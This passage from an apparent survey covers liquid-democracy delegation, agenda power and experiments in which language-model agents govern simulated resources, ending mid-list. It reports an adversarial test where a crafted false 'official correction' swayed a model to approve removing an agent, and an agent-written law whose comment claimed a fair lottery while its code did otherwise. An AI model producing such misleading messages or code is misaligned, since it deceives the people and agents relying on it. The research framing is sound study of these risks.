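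If Ben's agent passes its vote to Chen's, the delegations form a cycle and none of the three votes reaches a ballot. Grossi and Nitsche (2026) explain in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns* that LiquidFeedback reduces this problem by treating each delegation as a default. Anyone who votes directly suspends their own delegation for that vote. Once Dana's agent votes, the chain runs from Ben to Chen to Dana, so her agent casts three votes. If Ben's agent votes too, it casts one and Dana's casts two.

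Under this system, voters may have good reason to form cycles. *Cycles in Liquid Democracy* (Brill, Colley and colleagues, 2026) models voters who each take part with some probability and want someone with similar views to vote on their behalf when they don't. An agent at the end of a chain loses its vote whenever it is absent, so it gains by delegating to a like-minded agent earlier in the chain. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, every group of linked voters contains exactly one cycle once nobody can gain by changing delegates. However, a cycle gives little protection against absence if its members run on the same server and fail together.

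A voter can also name backup delegates and fill in a ballot that counts only if every delegate fails. Li and Pournaras (2026), in *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, simulated this with data from 20 real votes on local budgets. When the 30 percent of delegates with the most delegated votes failed, 26 percent of all ballots were lost if voters had named a single delegate. Ranked backups reduced the loss to 17 percent, and adding a personal ballot reduced it to 3 percent. An agent can prepare this extra ballot with little effort, though few people would.

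### Splitting a vote among several delegates

In *Propagational Proxy Voting*, Sakai, Atchade-Adelomou and colleagues (2025) let each voter divide one vote among options and other voters. They trace where the parts go with an absorbing Markov chain, a random process that moves between states until it reaches one it cannot leave. The voters are the states it moves between, and the options are the states where it stops.

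Suppose the market votes on the cap. Ana's agent votes no and Chen's agent votes yes. Ben's agent passes 80 percent of its vote to Dana's agent and 20 percent to Ana's. Dana's agent casts half of its vote for yes and passes the other half to Ben's.

Half of Dana's vote becomes a yes immediately. Ben's agent sends back 80 percent of the other half, so 0.4 of a vote returns to Dana's agent, and half of that becomes a yes. The amounts shrink each time around:

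0.5 + 0.2 + 0.08 + … = 5/6

| Agent | Share ending as yes | Share ending as no |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 0 | 1 |
| Ben's | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Chen's | 1 | 0 |
| Dana's | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1.5 |

For larger groups, let *D* be the matrix of shares that voters pass to each other and *P* the matrix of shares they put on options, with one column per voter. The final shares are

P(I + D + D² + …) = P(I − D)⁻¹

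where *I* is the identity matrix and each power of *D* follows the votes one step further. Partial cycles cause no trouble, but if Ben's and Dana's agents passed everything to each other, their votes would circulate forever.

Sakai and colleagues tried the method with 69 students and 20 budget proposals from Cambridge, Massachusetts. A plan for smart recycling bins and trash compactors won with 4.6 of the 69 votes. When the researchers converted the same ratings into undivided votes, pedestrian safety won with 15.9. The students might have chosen differently if they had known that they couldn't split their votes.

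### Why a better delegate can make a group worse

In 2018, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia proved a theorem about delegation on questions with a right answer. In their model, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, voter *i* is right with probability pᵢ, independently of the others. The gain from a delegation mechanism is

P(group is right with delegation) − P(group is right when everyone votes)

A mechanism has positive gain if this difference is above zero in some cases. It does no harm if, for any tolerance ε > 0, the loss is at most ε in every sufficiently large group. It is local if each voter's decision depends only on the voters it is connected to. The theorem is that no local mechanism can both have positive gain and do no harm, even if voters delegate only to more accurate voters.

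If 101 independent voters are each right 60 percent of the time, their majority is right about 98 percent of the time. If they all delegate to one voter who is right 70 percent of the time, the group is right only 70 percent of the time. As the group grows, the accuracy of direct voting approaches 100 percent while that of delegation stays at 70 percent, so the loss from delegating grows toward 30 percentage points.

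Delegation could have helped if the other voters had been less accurate. If 101 voters are each right 45 percent of the time, the majority is right about 16 percent of the time, and the same delegate raises this to 70 percent. A voter who knows only that one neighbor is more accurate can't tell these cases apart and can't see how many others are about to choose the same delegate.

A small amount of delegation would be better. For independent voters, the most accurate weights are proportional to log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance that a voter is right, so a voter who is right 70 percent of the time should count about 2.1 times as much as one who is right 60 percent of the time. If votes can't be split, only one of the hundred ordinary voters should delegate, and they would need to agree on which one. If they can, each voter can pass on about 1 percent of their vote. *Tracking Truth by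 Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy* (Zhang and Grossi, 2021) shows that split delegation makes it possible to find the most accurate arrangement, which full delegation may not produce.

### When copies should delegate

If the 101 voters are near-copies that make the same mistakes, direct voting is right only about 60 percent of the time. Delegating to a voter who is right 70 percent of the time then raises accuracy by about 10 percentage points, because the other votes contained almost no independent information.

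The same can hold for voters that are merely similar. In Li and Hai's model of committees of AI agents, a very large group of voters that are each right 60 percent of the time is right about 63 percent of the time if their latent correlation is 0.58. That is roughly the average Li and Hai report for open-weight models from different families. At any latent correlation above about 0.23, a single delegate that is right 70 percent of the time would do better than the whole group. But the delegate has to be more accurate than the voters, so another copy of the same agent would not help.

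Average accuracy can also be a poor guide to choosing a delegate. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which voters delegate before seeing a public report that is equally likely to be accurate or misleading. One voter is always right after an accurate report but only 40 percent of the time after a misleading one, an average of 70 percent. The others are right 60 percent of the time either way. If everyone delegates to the voter with the higher average, a large group goes from almost always right to right 70 percent of the time.

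Gilbert and colleagues also give a case where voters should delegate to others with lower average accuracy. Half of the group is right 60 percent of the time, whether it receives report A or report B. The other half is right 30 percent of the time after report A and always right after report B, which averages 65 percent. In a large group, a direct vote fails after report A and succeeds after report B. If each voter in the second half delegates to a different voter in the first half, the majority is almost always right after either report.

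One of their remedies is to delegate only to voters who are more accurate by some margin after either report. An AI agent that does well on ordinary questions but bases its answers on whatever document it read last would not qualify.

### Choosing delegates independently

Halpern and colleagues reached more favorable results by changing how voters choose delegates. Any voter can delegate to any other, and the choice is partly random. In one version, less accurate voters are more likely to delegate but choose someone at random. In another, everyone is equally likely to delegate, and more accurate voters receive somewhat more delegated votes. Both versions have positive gain and do no harm, under definitions that account for the randomness.

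Votes stay spread out because most delegation chains are short. If every voter has a one-half chance of delegating to another voter chosen at random, each voter receives half a delegation on average. The expected number of voters whose chains reach a given voter, including that voter, is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or about two. Some voters collect more, but their share of the total shrinks as the group grows.

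The result holds only if voters choose independently, and agents running on the same model may not. Nearly all the models in *The One-Word Census* named the same tree, and agents asked to name an expert might also nearly all name the same one.

*Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* (Mooers, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment by Berinsky and colleagues in which groups of people who knew each other answered general-knowledge questions. The results showed encouraging signs that people delegate to more competent voters and avoid concentrating votes too much. But the experiment was small, and the groups did not answer significantly more questions correctly.

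Mooers and colleagues prove that some delegation can improve on majority voting in any finite group that has known experts and at least two other voters, some of whom may be barely better than chance. They tested this with 300 participants, mostly students, who had to guess which of two boxes held a prize. The experts' hints were right 70 percent of the time. Everyone else received hints with a known accuracy between 50 and 70 percent. These non-experts could vote or, depending on the session, delegate or abstain.

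| Chance that the group is right | 5 voters, 1 expert | 15 voters, 3 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Best use of delegation | 73.1% | 84.3% |
| Best use of abstention | 72.4% | 84.9% |

Delegation works best when only about one in five non-experts delegate in the small group and one in six in the large one. Participants delegated two to three and a half times as often. The researchers used the participants' choices to simulate many more votes. When delegation and full voting gave different answers, full voting was right more than two thirds of the time. Abstention rates were close to the best level, and when abstention and full voting gave different answers, abstention was usually right.

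Choosing between a hint that is right 55 percent of the time and an expert who is right 70 percent of the time seems easy if a voter forgets that others are making the same choice. But people also delegated often in a second experiment, where they judged the direction of moving dots and weren't told how accurate anyone was. Full voting did best there, and delegation did worst.

All of this assumes that voters want the same outcome. When they don't, a well-informed delegate can still vote against the interests of the people they represent. Li and Pournaras simulated delegation using a budget vote in the Swiss town of Aarau. Most people who delegated supported a free clothes exchange, but it went unfunded in 98 percent of runs because the delegates, who were older, gave it few points. When each delegate instead cast the average ballot of everyone they represented, the exchange won funding every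 time.

### Delegation between samples from one model

Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, applied split delegation to repeated answers from one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. For each question, the method works as follows:

1. The model answers 128 times, and the system divides the answers into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer.
2. A group keeps more of its vote the more its eight answers agree.
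3. It passes the rest to groups with similar written reasoning. The similarity measure first subtracts what all 128 answers have in common, since otherwise every group would look alike.
4. The Markov chain described above adds up the votes.

Delegation answered 42.2 percent of the 12,032 questions on the MMLU-Pro test correctly, and majority voting 40.7 percent. The whole difference came from the 8,099 questions on which fewer than 12 groups agreed, where delegation scored 30.2 percent and majority voting 28.0 percent. Delegation corrected the majority's answer on 366 of those questions and replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 185. A method that chose the right answer whenever at least one group had it would have scored 44.7 percent overall.

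The paper also derives when a minority can win. Suppose *k* groups support A and *m* support B, with *n* groups in total. For each side, let *r* be the weight it passes on divided by the weight it keeps, and λ the share of the passed weight that goes to the other side. B wins if

n(r_A λ_A − r_B λ_B) > k − m

In one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. The ten had reached their answer by unrelated lines of reasoning and passed more than half of their delegated weight to the six, whose reasoning was much more alike. The left side of the formula was about 5.4, more than the majority's lead of four, so the minority won. The formula predicted the winner for 96.5 percent of the contested questions it applied to. It also implies that a lead of 12 to 4 can't be overturned if the larger side keeps at least two thirds of its weight.

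The method fails when the model is consistently wrong. On an engineering question with a tie for first place, the groups with the wrong answer agreed more internally, so they kept more weight and won. Having the model rate its own answers would not have helped, because its ratings were slightly worse than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

These results come from one small model and one test. The method would also be risky in a population whose agents have different owners. It favors agents that give similar reasons, so Ana could have her six agents give nearly identical reasons and attract votes from all the agents whose reasons were less alike.

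### Limits on delegated power

Delegated votes can concentrate in one person even when nobody cheats. One professor in the Pirate Party received so many delegations on LiquidFeedback that, as *Der Spiegel* put it, his "vote was like a decree". Li and Pournaras argue that visible delegations make this worse, because voters choose delegates who already look popular. In their Aarau simulation, the leading delegate received 14 percent of first-choice delegations when choices were secret and 64 percent when choices were visible and voters strongly tended to follow the crowd. They had no data on how strong that tendency is in practice.

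A cap on the number of votes each delegate can collect would address the problem directly. Halpern and colleagues report that Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia showed that delegation can have positive gain and do no harm if the cap grows more slowly than √(log n), where *n* is the number of voters. That is very strict, since √(log n) is below four even for a million voters. A milder proposal lets each voter name several acceptable delegates and has a central system choose among them to keep the most votes held by any one delegate as low as possible.

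Grossi and Nitsche warn against limiting the length of chains instead. If each agent votes directly with probability *p*, and otherwise passes on its own vote and any it has received, a delegate who votes can expect to cast

1 + Σ (1 − p)ᵈ

votes, where the sum covers everyone whose chain leads to the delegate and *d* is the number of steps each vote must travel. With *p* at one half, 10,000 direct delegations bring an expected 5,001 votes, but a single chain of 10,000 voters brings only about two. A ban on long chains could therefore push voters to delegate directly to a few well-known agents.

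But averages can hide occasional extreme concentration of votes. If an outage took all the other agents in the chain offline, the delegate at the end would cast all 10,001 votes. The formula assumes that agents take part independently, which is doubtful if many of them share a host or an owner.

A cap per delegate also fails if one operator can run many delegates. Ana could split the votes she collects among her six agents and keep each under the limit. The cap should therefore apply to the principal behind the agents. Even then, a hundred delegates with different owners might all use the same model. Li and Pournaras point out that one fault or bias in a shared model can affect every vote that people delegate to it.

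### Taking a vote back in time

LiquidFeedback users can recall a delegation at any time, but that helps only if they notice a problem before the next vote. If the market votes once a minute and Dana checks her agent once a day, up to 1,440 votes could take place before she intervenes. Ben's agent could also pass her vote to Ana's agent a second before the count, even though Dana never chose Ana.

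Delegations can instead end by default. Xia and colleagues note that permissions for agents on blockchains can already depend on an expiry time or a spending limit. Dana could limit her agent's delegation to routine scheduling, forbid further transfer, and have the delegation expire after 20 votes or one day, whichever came first. If she didn't renew it in time, her agent could vote directly or abstain.

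For important rules, the market could wait a day after the count before putting the rule into effect, so principals could withdraw delegated votes and trigger a recount. Secret delegations would make this harder. In the system that Li and Pournaras propose, nobody can see the delegation graph until the votes are ready to count, so Dana couldn't tell beforehand that Ben's agent had passed her vote to Ana's.

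The market could also stop new delegations an hour before each important vote, which would prevent last-second transfers. It should still allow recalls and direct votes during that hour, because a complete freeze would stop Dana from taking her vote back from a delegate she no longer trusts.

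## How the proposal and the ballot shape what agents pass

Even voters who can recall a delegation at any time can only choose among the proposals put to them. Agenda power is the ability to decide which proposals come to a vote and in what order. Ratification is the step at which voters accept or reject a proposal. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) describe it as the second of four steps in a decision process, after initiation and before implementation and monitoring. They argue that large companies, whose managers bear little of the financial risk, survive partly because the people who ratify and monitor decisions are not the ones who initiate and implement them.

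The person who writes a proposal often controls more than its subject. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) points out that the author of a DAO proposal chooses the options, their wording and their order, and can then campaign and vote for a favorite. When the voters are AI agents, someone also decides whether they see a summary of the proposed rule, a forecast of its effects or its code.

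### How a majority can vote for what nobody wants

Suppose the computing market has a surplus to spend, and everyone gets a refund unless a vote changes that. Ana's agent decides what comes to a vote, and the agents of Ben, Chen and Dana vote. Ana likes new chips best, then a faster network, then storage, and a refund least. The voters rank the options like this:

- Ben: refund, chips, network, storage
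- Chen: network, storage, refund, chips
- Dana: storage, refund, chips, network

Ana's agent proposes storage, which beats the refund by two to one. It then proposes the network, which beats storage, and finally chips, which beat the network, both by the same margin. The market buys chips, although all three voters prefer the refund to chips.

The rankings come from an example in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022). The trick was already known to work on voters who consider only the current vote, and the paper shows that it can also work on voters who look ahead. If there are exactly three rounds, voters can work out that accepting storage leads to chips and that rejecting it leads to the network. Two of the three voters prefer chips to the network, so storage still passes.

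Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the agenda setter gets their favorite outcome from any starting point if, for every other outcome, there is an alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. A vote on a single number, such as the cap on morning hours, usually fails this condition. Votes that bundle several issues or include side payments often meet it, so a community can limit agenda power by voting on each issue separately. A fixed deadline helps the setter, because voters are better protected when negotiations can always continue.

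### Compromises that never reach a vote

Rosenthal (2012) writes in *The Setter Model* that predicting how such votes will end requires knowing what the agenda setter and the voters want and what information everyone has. An experiment with language models shows how much a small change in the setter's information can matter. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Fuad Ali (2026) had one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, play three representatives, each told to earn as many points as possible for its own group. One representative heard a request from another and then chose which plan to put to a vote. The plan needed all three votes to pass, and if it failed, every group got a fallback payoff.

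In one game, the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points to the three groups. The second group's representative requested a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first offered one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second voted no, and all three groups were left with the fallback. Someone who saw only the votes would blame the second representative, even though it had asked for a plan that was better than the fallback for every group.

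The representative who stood to lose made such a request in all 60 games of the final experiment. Only six games ended with a plan that benefited everyone, although a proposer choosing at random among the four available plans would have offered such a plan half the time. The number rose to 31 when the proposer was also shown how many groups gained under each plan, which it could already have worked out from the payoffs it had. It had also already been reminded that it needed three yes votes.

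In an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1, Fuad Ali compared voting rules. Where the groups' interests conflicted, majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, each at one group's expense. Unanimity passed only two, both of which helped everyone. A veto therefore protected the minority but rarely led to a better offer. Voting on the threatened representative's own request might have led to one, but the experiment didn't test this.

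### A shared lake, with and without leaders

Governing a shared resource is harder than choosing from four plans, because agents have to think of the rules themselves. A common test is GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. In its fishing scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose their catches, then see and discuss what everyone took. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent can take ten tons from a full lake every month without shrinking the stock. If less than five tons remain, the fishery collapses.

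The agents can make promises but have no way to enforce them. GPT-4o, the best model in the original tests, kept the resource going for 12 months in 53 percent of runs across the fishery and two similar scenarios.

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections. Before each harvest, four candidates with different degrees of selfishness each publish an agenda, and the other agents elect one of them by plurality. The winner's agenda guides the group but is not binding, because agents still choose their catches in private. Only the leader sees the true catches, and it reports them to the group, so it can lie about them.

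Groups with elected leaders caught 55.4 percent more fish in total than groups without leaders and survived 128.6 percent longer. Compared with groups that had a fixed leader, they caught only 16.7 percent more and survived 35.5 percent longer. The fixed-leader average includes groups that had a highly competitive leader. Among eight-agent groups running on GPT-4o with instructions to be honest, those with a fixed leader who cared about the group caught an average total of 221 units, against 179 for those with elected leaders. Elections thus seem to help mainly by keeping bad leaders out, as competitive candidates often received no votes.

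Some of the gain over leaderless groups may come from the candidates' instructions rather than from leadership. Four of the eight agents in an election group were candidates, and many of them had instructions to care about others. Altruistic candidates sometimes caught almost nothing, which would have left more fish in the lake whoever won.

### Laws that run as code

In GovSim-SelfGovern, a version of the fishery that Rehm (2026) describes in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, the agents' decisions do bind. Five agents write laws as Python code, and the simulation runs the ones they pass. Each round works as follows:

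1. The agents choose their catches.
2. They talk, and each may propose a law.
3. A sandbox, a closed test environment, runs each law on a copy of the current state. If the law breaks a limit, its author sees the error and has up to two chances to fix it.
4. The agents vote by majority. For each valid law, they see a one-sentence summary and a list of its immediate effects, but not the code.
5. Laws that pass run again every round until the agents amend or repeal them.

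A law can limit catches, impose penalties, move resources between agents and a shared treasury, or remove members. It can't create resources, set a catch limit that forces an agent to starve, or remove the last agent. These restrictions are entrenched, since no vote can change them.

Elsewhere, agents have made laws that nothing enforced, as in the first season of Emergence World, a simulated town that *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes. Enforcing laws through code solves that problem if everyone trusts whoever runs the code. Such trust is easy when one researcher controls the whole simulation but harder in a market with four owners.

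Each agent needs seven units of fish per round. It can make up a shortfall from its savings, but it starves if they run out. If *S* is the stock, *C* the lake's capacity and *t* the round, then

Sₜ₊₁ = min(Cₜ₊₁, 2 × (Sₜ − total catch))

as long as the catch doesn't exceed the stock. The three levels of scarcity differ only in capacity:

| Level | Capacity | Sustainable catch at the end | Needed by five agents |
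|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | Stays at 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Duress | Falls from 100 to 65 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fatal scarcity | Falls from 100 to 56 | 28 | 35 |

Under duress, all five agents can barely survive for 12 rounds if they save some of the early surplus. Under fatal scarcity, the lake can't sustain all five. Once capacity has reached 56, five agents take 35 units from a full lake and leave 21, which double to 42. The next harvest leaves seven units, which double to 14, enough for two agents. Four agents would take only 28 units from a full lake, and the remaining 28 would double back to 56 each round. Removing one member early could therefore save the rest.

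### Survival under self-government

Rehm ran each version 40 times, five times with each of eight models from four companies. The main measure is the share of runs that last all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Deliberate removals don't count against a run.

| Level | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement under abundance is not statistically significant after correction for the six comparisons made (p = 0.211), although it would be if tested alone (p = 0.035).

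The 2.5 percent under fatal scarcity is a single run, and it is an odd success because its agents passed a law that removed four of the five members, including the law's author. A comment in the code described a fair lottery, but the code chose members by how long they had been active. Three of the four agents selected for removal voted for the law.

Rehm also tried three changes under fatal scarcity. Letting agents reason at length before they proposed and voted raised survival without starvation to 27.5 percent. So did starting with 100 units in the treasury, which the agents still had to pass laws to distribute. Agents removed members in all eleven successful runs with extended reasoning, but all five agents stayed alive in ten of the eleven successful runs with a treasury.

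The remaining change let a single agent, the dictator, enact laws without a vote. Survival reached 15 percent, which is not a statistically significant improvement. Dictators enacted every removal law that came up, but they enacted only 3.3 laws in total per run, compared with 3.7 under majority voting and 10.6 with extended reasoning, so the result doesn't show how well a more active dictator would do.

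### The ratification bottleneck

In the standard runs with voting, across all three levels of scarcity, agents proposed 2,171 valid laws and passed 531. Their success depended heavily on what the laws did:

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim's name in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal under a condition not yet met | 4.5% | 7.1% |

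In Fuad Ali's bargaining games, good plans failed because they never reached the voters. In Rehm's study, agents often proposed removals but almost never approved them, so Rehm identifies the vote as the bottleneck.

Self-interest explains part of this. Nearly all removal laws set a criterion instead of naming a member, so authors could learn from the preview that their own law would remove them. Under fatal scarcity without extended reasoning, authors voted for their own removal laws 66 percent of the time if the preview listed only other agents, but 19 percent of the time if it listed the author. But even agents who would have stayed voted for removals only 18 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for agents on the list.

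Some of these laws deserved to fail. Removing one member early is enough, but 91 of the 118 laws that named victims under fatal scarcity would have removed at least two at once. Groups that had already overfished may have needed to remove more members, but by then it may have been too late. All seven runs that first removed someone in the opening three rounds avoided starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until halfway or later. These few runs don't prove that early removal prevented starvation, because healthier groups may also have acted sooner.

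Extended reasoning made agents more likely to approve laws in general. Under fatal scarcity, the share of all proposals that passed rose from 24 to 62 percent. The pass rate for proposals to remove a named victim rose from 1.7 to 12.9 percent, still far below the 86.5 percent pass rate for catch limits.

### The same removal, now or later

Laws that named a victim may have differed in other ways from laws that didn't, so Rehm tested the preview itself by taking one law from a run and changing only a few details. The law limits catches when the stock falls to a threshold, then removes any member who can't meet their basic needs. With the threshold above the current stock, the removal happens during the sandbox test, and voters see who is removed. With the threshold at 10, the law isn't triggered during the test, so voters see no effects. In a harmless version, the law raises the struggling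 member's catch limit instead of removing them. The eight models cast 2,382 usable ballots.

| Version of the law | Approval |
|---|---|
| Removal now, victim named | 8.3% |
| Removal later, no name | 54.7% |
| Removal later, with a line naming the future victim | 32.6% |
| Harmless version, now | 60.1% |
| Harmless version, later | 63.0% |

The voters had noticed the removal. The summary said that the law would deactivate agents, and two thirds of those voting on the deferred version mentioned this in their reasons. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full source code, 80 percent mentioned it. Approval of the deferred removal fell from 74.3 to 35.4 percent, and approval of the immediate removal fell from 12.3 to 4.2 percent. Voters who read the code were also less willing to approve the harmless versions, so the code seems to have made them more cautious in general, though they still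 preferred deferred removal to immediate removal.

That preference may be partly reasonable. A law with a threshold of 10 removes someone only if the lake is nearly empty, which may never happen, so a voter could sensibly accept the law and still refuse to remove a member today.

The line naming the future victim is better evidence that presentation matters, because it lowered approval by 22 points without changing the law. In a follow-up test, naming the voter cut approval of a deferred removal from 54 to 15 percent, while naming another agent cut it only from 56 to 51 percent. For immediate removals, replacing the name with "1 agent" raised approval only from 9 to 15 percent, so hiding the name explains little of the gap in approval between immediate and deferred removals.

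Timing affects human choices similarly. Rogers and Bazerman (2008) found in *Future lock-in* that people more often choose what they think they should do when the choice takes effect in the distant future.

If a preview uses only current conditions, an author can easily make a harsh rule look harmless. In the computing market, Ana could propose suspending any principal whose jobs overrun during a shortage. On a quiet day, the preview would show no suspensions. The market could also preview the rule for a busy week and an outage, and show Dana whether it would suspend her in either case.

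### Framing a vote on one's own removal

In a separate test, Rehm had the models vote on a law that removes one named agent, either the voter or another agent. The 5,760 ballots varied the level of scarcity and the note, if any, in the prompt before the vote. Without a note, agents approved their own removal 4 percent of the time under abundance, 8 percent under duress and 34 percent under fatal scarcity. Under fatal scarcity, a note about duty to the community raised approval to 91 percent, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5 percent.

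Rehm describes this as the effect of a single sentence, but the note about duty is a short paragraph. The note also calls willingness to remove members a virtue and promises that sacrifice "will be rewarded at the end of the game". Rehm therefore treats the note's effect as an upper limit on what framing can do.

A note requiring due process lowered approval of removing another agent by 28 points, while a note that the removed agent would not survive lowered it by only 10. The due-process note allowed removal only after a documented violation, public evidence and a warning. The proposed law met none of these conditions, so the models may have rejected it to follow the rule, not because they cared more about procedure than death. Under every condition, the models reported an ethical concern on more than 90 percent of ballots, including many yes votes.

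All these results come from simulated groups of five agents with one shared resource, and each ballot test used a single law. Rehm didn't test secret ballots, other thresholds or control of the agenda. The agents in the ballot tests also had no history with each other, and a shared history might make real members harder to sway or remove.

False information can also change votes. In an exploratory test, Rehm searched for a message that would make Qwen 3.5 Flash approve a removal under abundance, where removing someone saves nobody. The most effective message looked like an official correction and falsely claimed that the lake could no longer support everyone, that the victim had agreed to leave, and that the victim would receive support afterward. Approval rose from 3 of 40 ballots to 37 of 40. The search tuned the message to one model, so it may not work on others. A voting system should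 still take facts about the shared resource from its own records and keep them separate from anything the agents write.

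## Rules agents write for themselves compared with rules given to them

In Rehm's fishery, the agents wrote their own laws and chose which to pass. In the computing market, someone else could write the rules instead. One argument for self-government is that those who live under a rule know best what it should be. Dana knows that her jobs can wait until the afternoon, which a designer might never learn from a server log. The argument for an outside designer is that they can test many rules in simulation before anyone has to live under them, and don't have to fear the penalties.

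### Six agents in three games

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) compared the two approaches in *Internal vs. External*. Each run had six agents, all on the model GPT-OSS-120B, in one of three games:

- **Gridworld (80 turns).** Two teams of three gather wood, stone and gems for building projects. Agents can attack and steal.
- **Public goods (40 rounds).** Each player gets ten tokens per round and decides how many to put into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally. If all six give everything, each receives 15 tokens. A player who gives nothing while the others give everything ends the round with 22.5, and the others with 12.5. Players can also pay one token to take three from someone else.
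- **Trading (40 rounds).** Agents exchange goods in pairs, each with private holdings and a private goal.

Every ten turns, an overseer removed the worst performer, who in the public goods game was the poorest player. Some groups had no constitution. Others started with a blank one and could amend it by simple majority every ten turns. The rest had a fixed constitution that a search program had evolved beforehand.

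The researchers scored each run as

S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C

where *P* is productivity, *V* the share of agents that survive and *C* the amount of conflict, each between 0 and 1. The overseer removes agents on a fixed schedule, so *V* was the same under all three methods. In the gridworld it was zero, because eight removals are more than enough for six agents. These are the average scores over ten runs:

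| Game | No rules | Self-written rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

The evolved rules did significantly better than the self-written ones in the first two games. Self-written rules did clearly better than no rules only in the public goods game. In the trading game, chance could explain the differences. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that no general rule helps there because a good offer depends on what the other trader privately wants.

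The comparison gives the evolved rules some advantages. The search program had tested its drafts in dozens of complete games, while the agents wrote their rules during the scored game and played its first ten turns without any. The researchers also chose to report the evolved constitution with the highest average over the same ten runs they used for the comparison.

### When contributing becomes wasteful

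Another 90 runs kept the evolved public goods rules but lowered the multiplier to test the effect of changed incentives. At 1.0, contributing no longer creates wealth, and at 0.75 it destroys a quarter of every token contributed.

| Multiplier | No rules | Self-written rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

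The evolved rules went from best to worst because they still called for everyone to contribute ten tokens. Their score looks stable only because *P* compares wealth with what full contribution would earn, and that benchmark falls from 15 tokens a round to 7.5. So agents under these rules earned about half as much, with nearly the same score.

Niranjani and colleagues conclude that self-written rules follow the incentives, since agents can see the multiplier when they vote. Their published averages suggest a different explanation. The score counts tokens spent on punishment as conflict, so wealth and score together show roughly how much agents contributed and how much they punished. These estimates are not figures from the paper:

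| Estimate | No rules | Self-written rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution per round at 1.5 | 1.4 | 3.4 | 9.7 |
| Contribution per round at 0.75 | 0 | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| Punishment tokens per game at 1.5 | 55 | 20 | Almost none |
| Punishment tokens per game at 0.75 | 73 | 16 | Almost none |

Agents with self-written rules gave about as much when contributing was wasteful as when it was beneficial. Agents without rules adapted better to the wasteful case by giving nothing, but they lost more wealth to punishment. Because the overseer removes the poorest player, they may have been punishing to attack rivals rather than to enforce cooperation. Agents with self-written rules scored higher at 0.75 because they fought less, even though they wasted more.

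### Did the agents avoid punishment?

The evolved public goods constitution has three rules: contribute ten tokens, spend one token to punish someone who gave less in the previous round, and announce that you will contribute. Niranjani and colleagues report that no self-governing group in 30 runs proposed punishment. They argue that such groups are reluctant to punish their own members, and that this explains much of why the evolved rules did better.

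That claim is narrow because punishment here means an agent paying to reduce another agent's payoff, which agents could do only in the ten public goods runs. The supporting table also covers only rules in the final constitutions, so it can't show what agents proposed and voted down.

Groups adopted other kinds of penalties in 29 of the 30 runs. One gridworld constitution cut an agent's "resource share" by 5 percent if it contributed too little, and one trading constitution threatened elimination after repeated warnings. But the game had no resource shares to cut, and the overseer ignored the constitution. Nothing enforced the agents' laws, as in the first season of Emergence World. The problem seems to have been less a reluctance to punish than a mistaken belief about who would carry out the penalties.

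The two methods also started with different information. The search program's instructions described the punishment action, what a player gave up to use it and what effect it had, and they gave the formula for the score. The printed instructions for proposing and voting included none of this, although players learned about punishment during the game. The researchers switched off the debate stage, so what they call deliberation was a round of proposals followed directly by a vote.

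Experiments with people suggest that self-governing groups do not necessarily avoid sanctions. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites a study in which people chose to move to groups that could punish free-riders. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tests more directly whether language-model agents avoid sanctions by giving them the same choice in every round.

It is also unclear whether the punishment rule helped. Agents under the evolved constitution hardly punished anyone, perhaps because the threat was enough, or because they obeyed the instruction to contribute ten tokens. Runs without the punishment rule would have helped to separate these explanations, but the study has none.

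Other evidence favors the second explanation. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), players could contribute up to 20 tokens. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered those of language-model agents by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Models also differ in how they punish. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents punished sparingly and did somewhat better, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources.

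### How a search program evolves rules

The search method comes from an earlier study by an overlapping team. Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, used a 40-turn version of the gridworld in which two of the six agents survive. The search works like this:

1. Start with a few rules in plain language, each with a priority. The first set told agents to sabotage the other team, hoard resources and put their own survival first.
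2. Run the game twice under these rules and average the scores.
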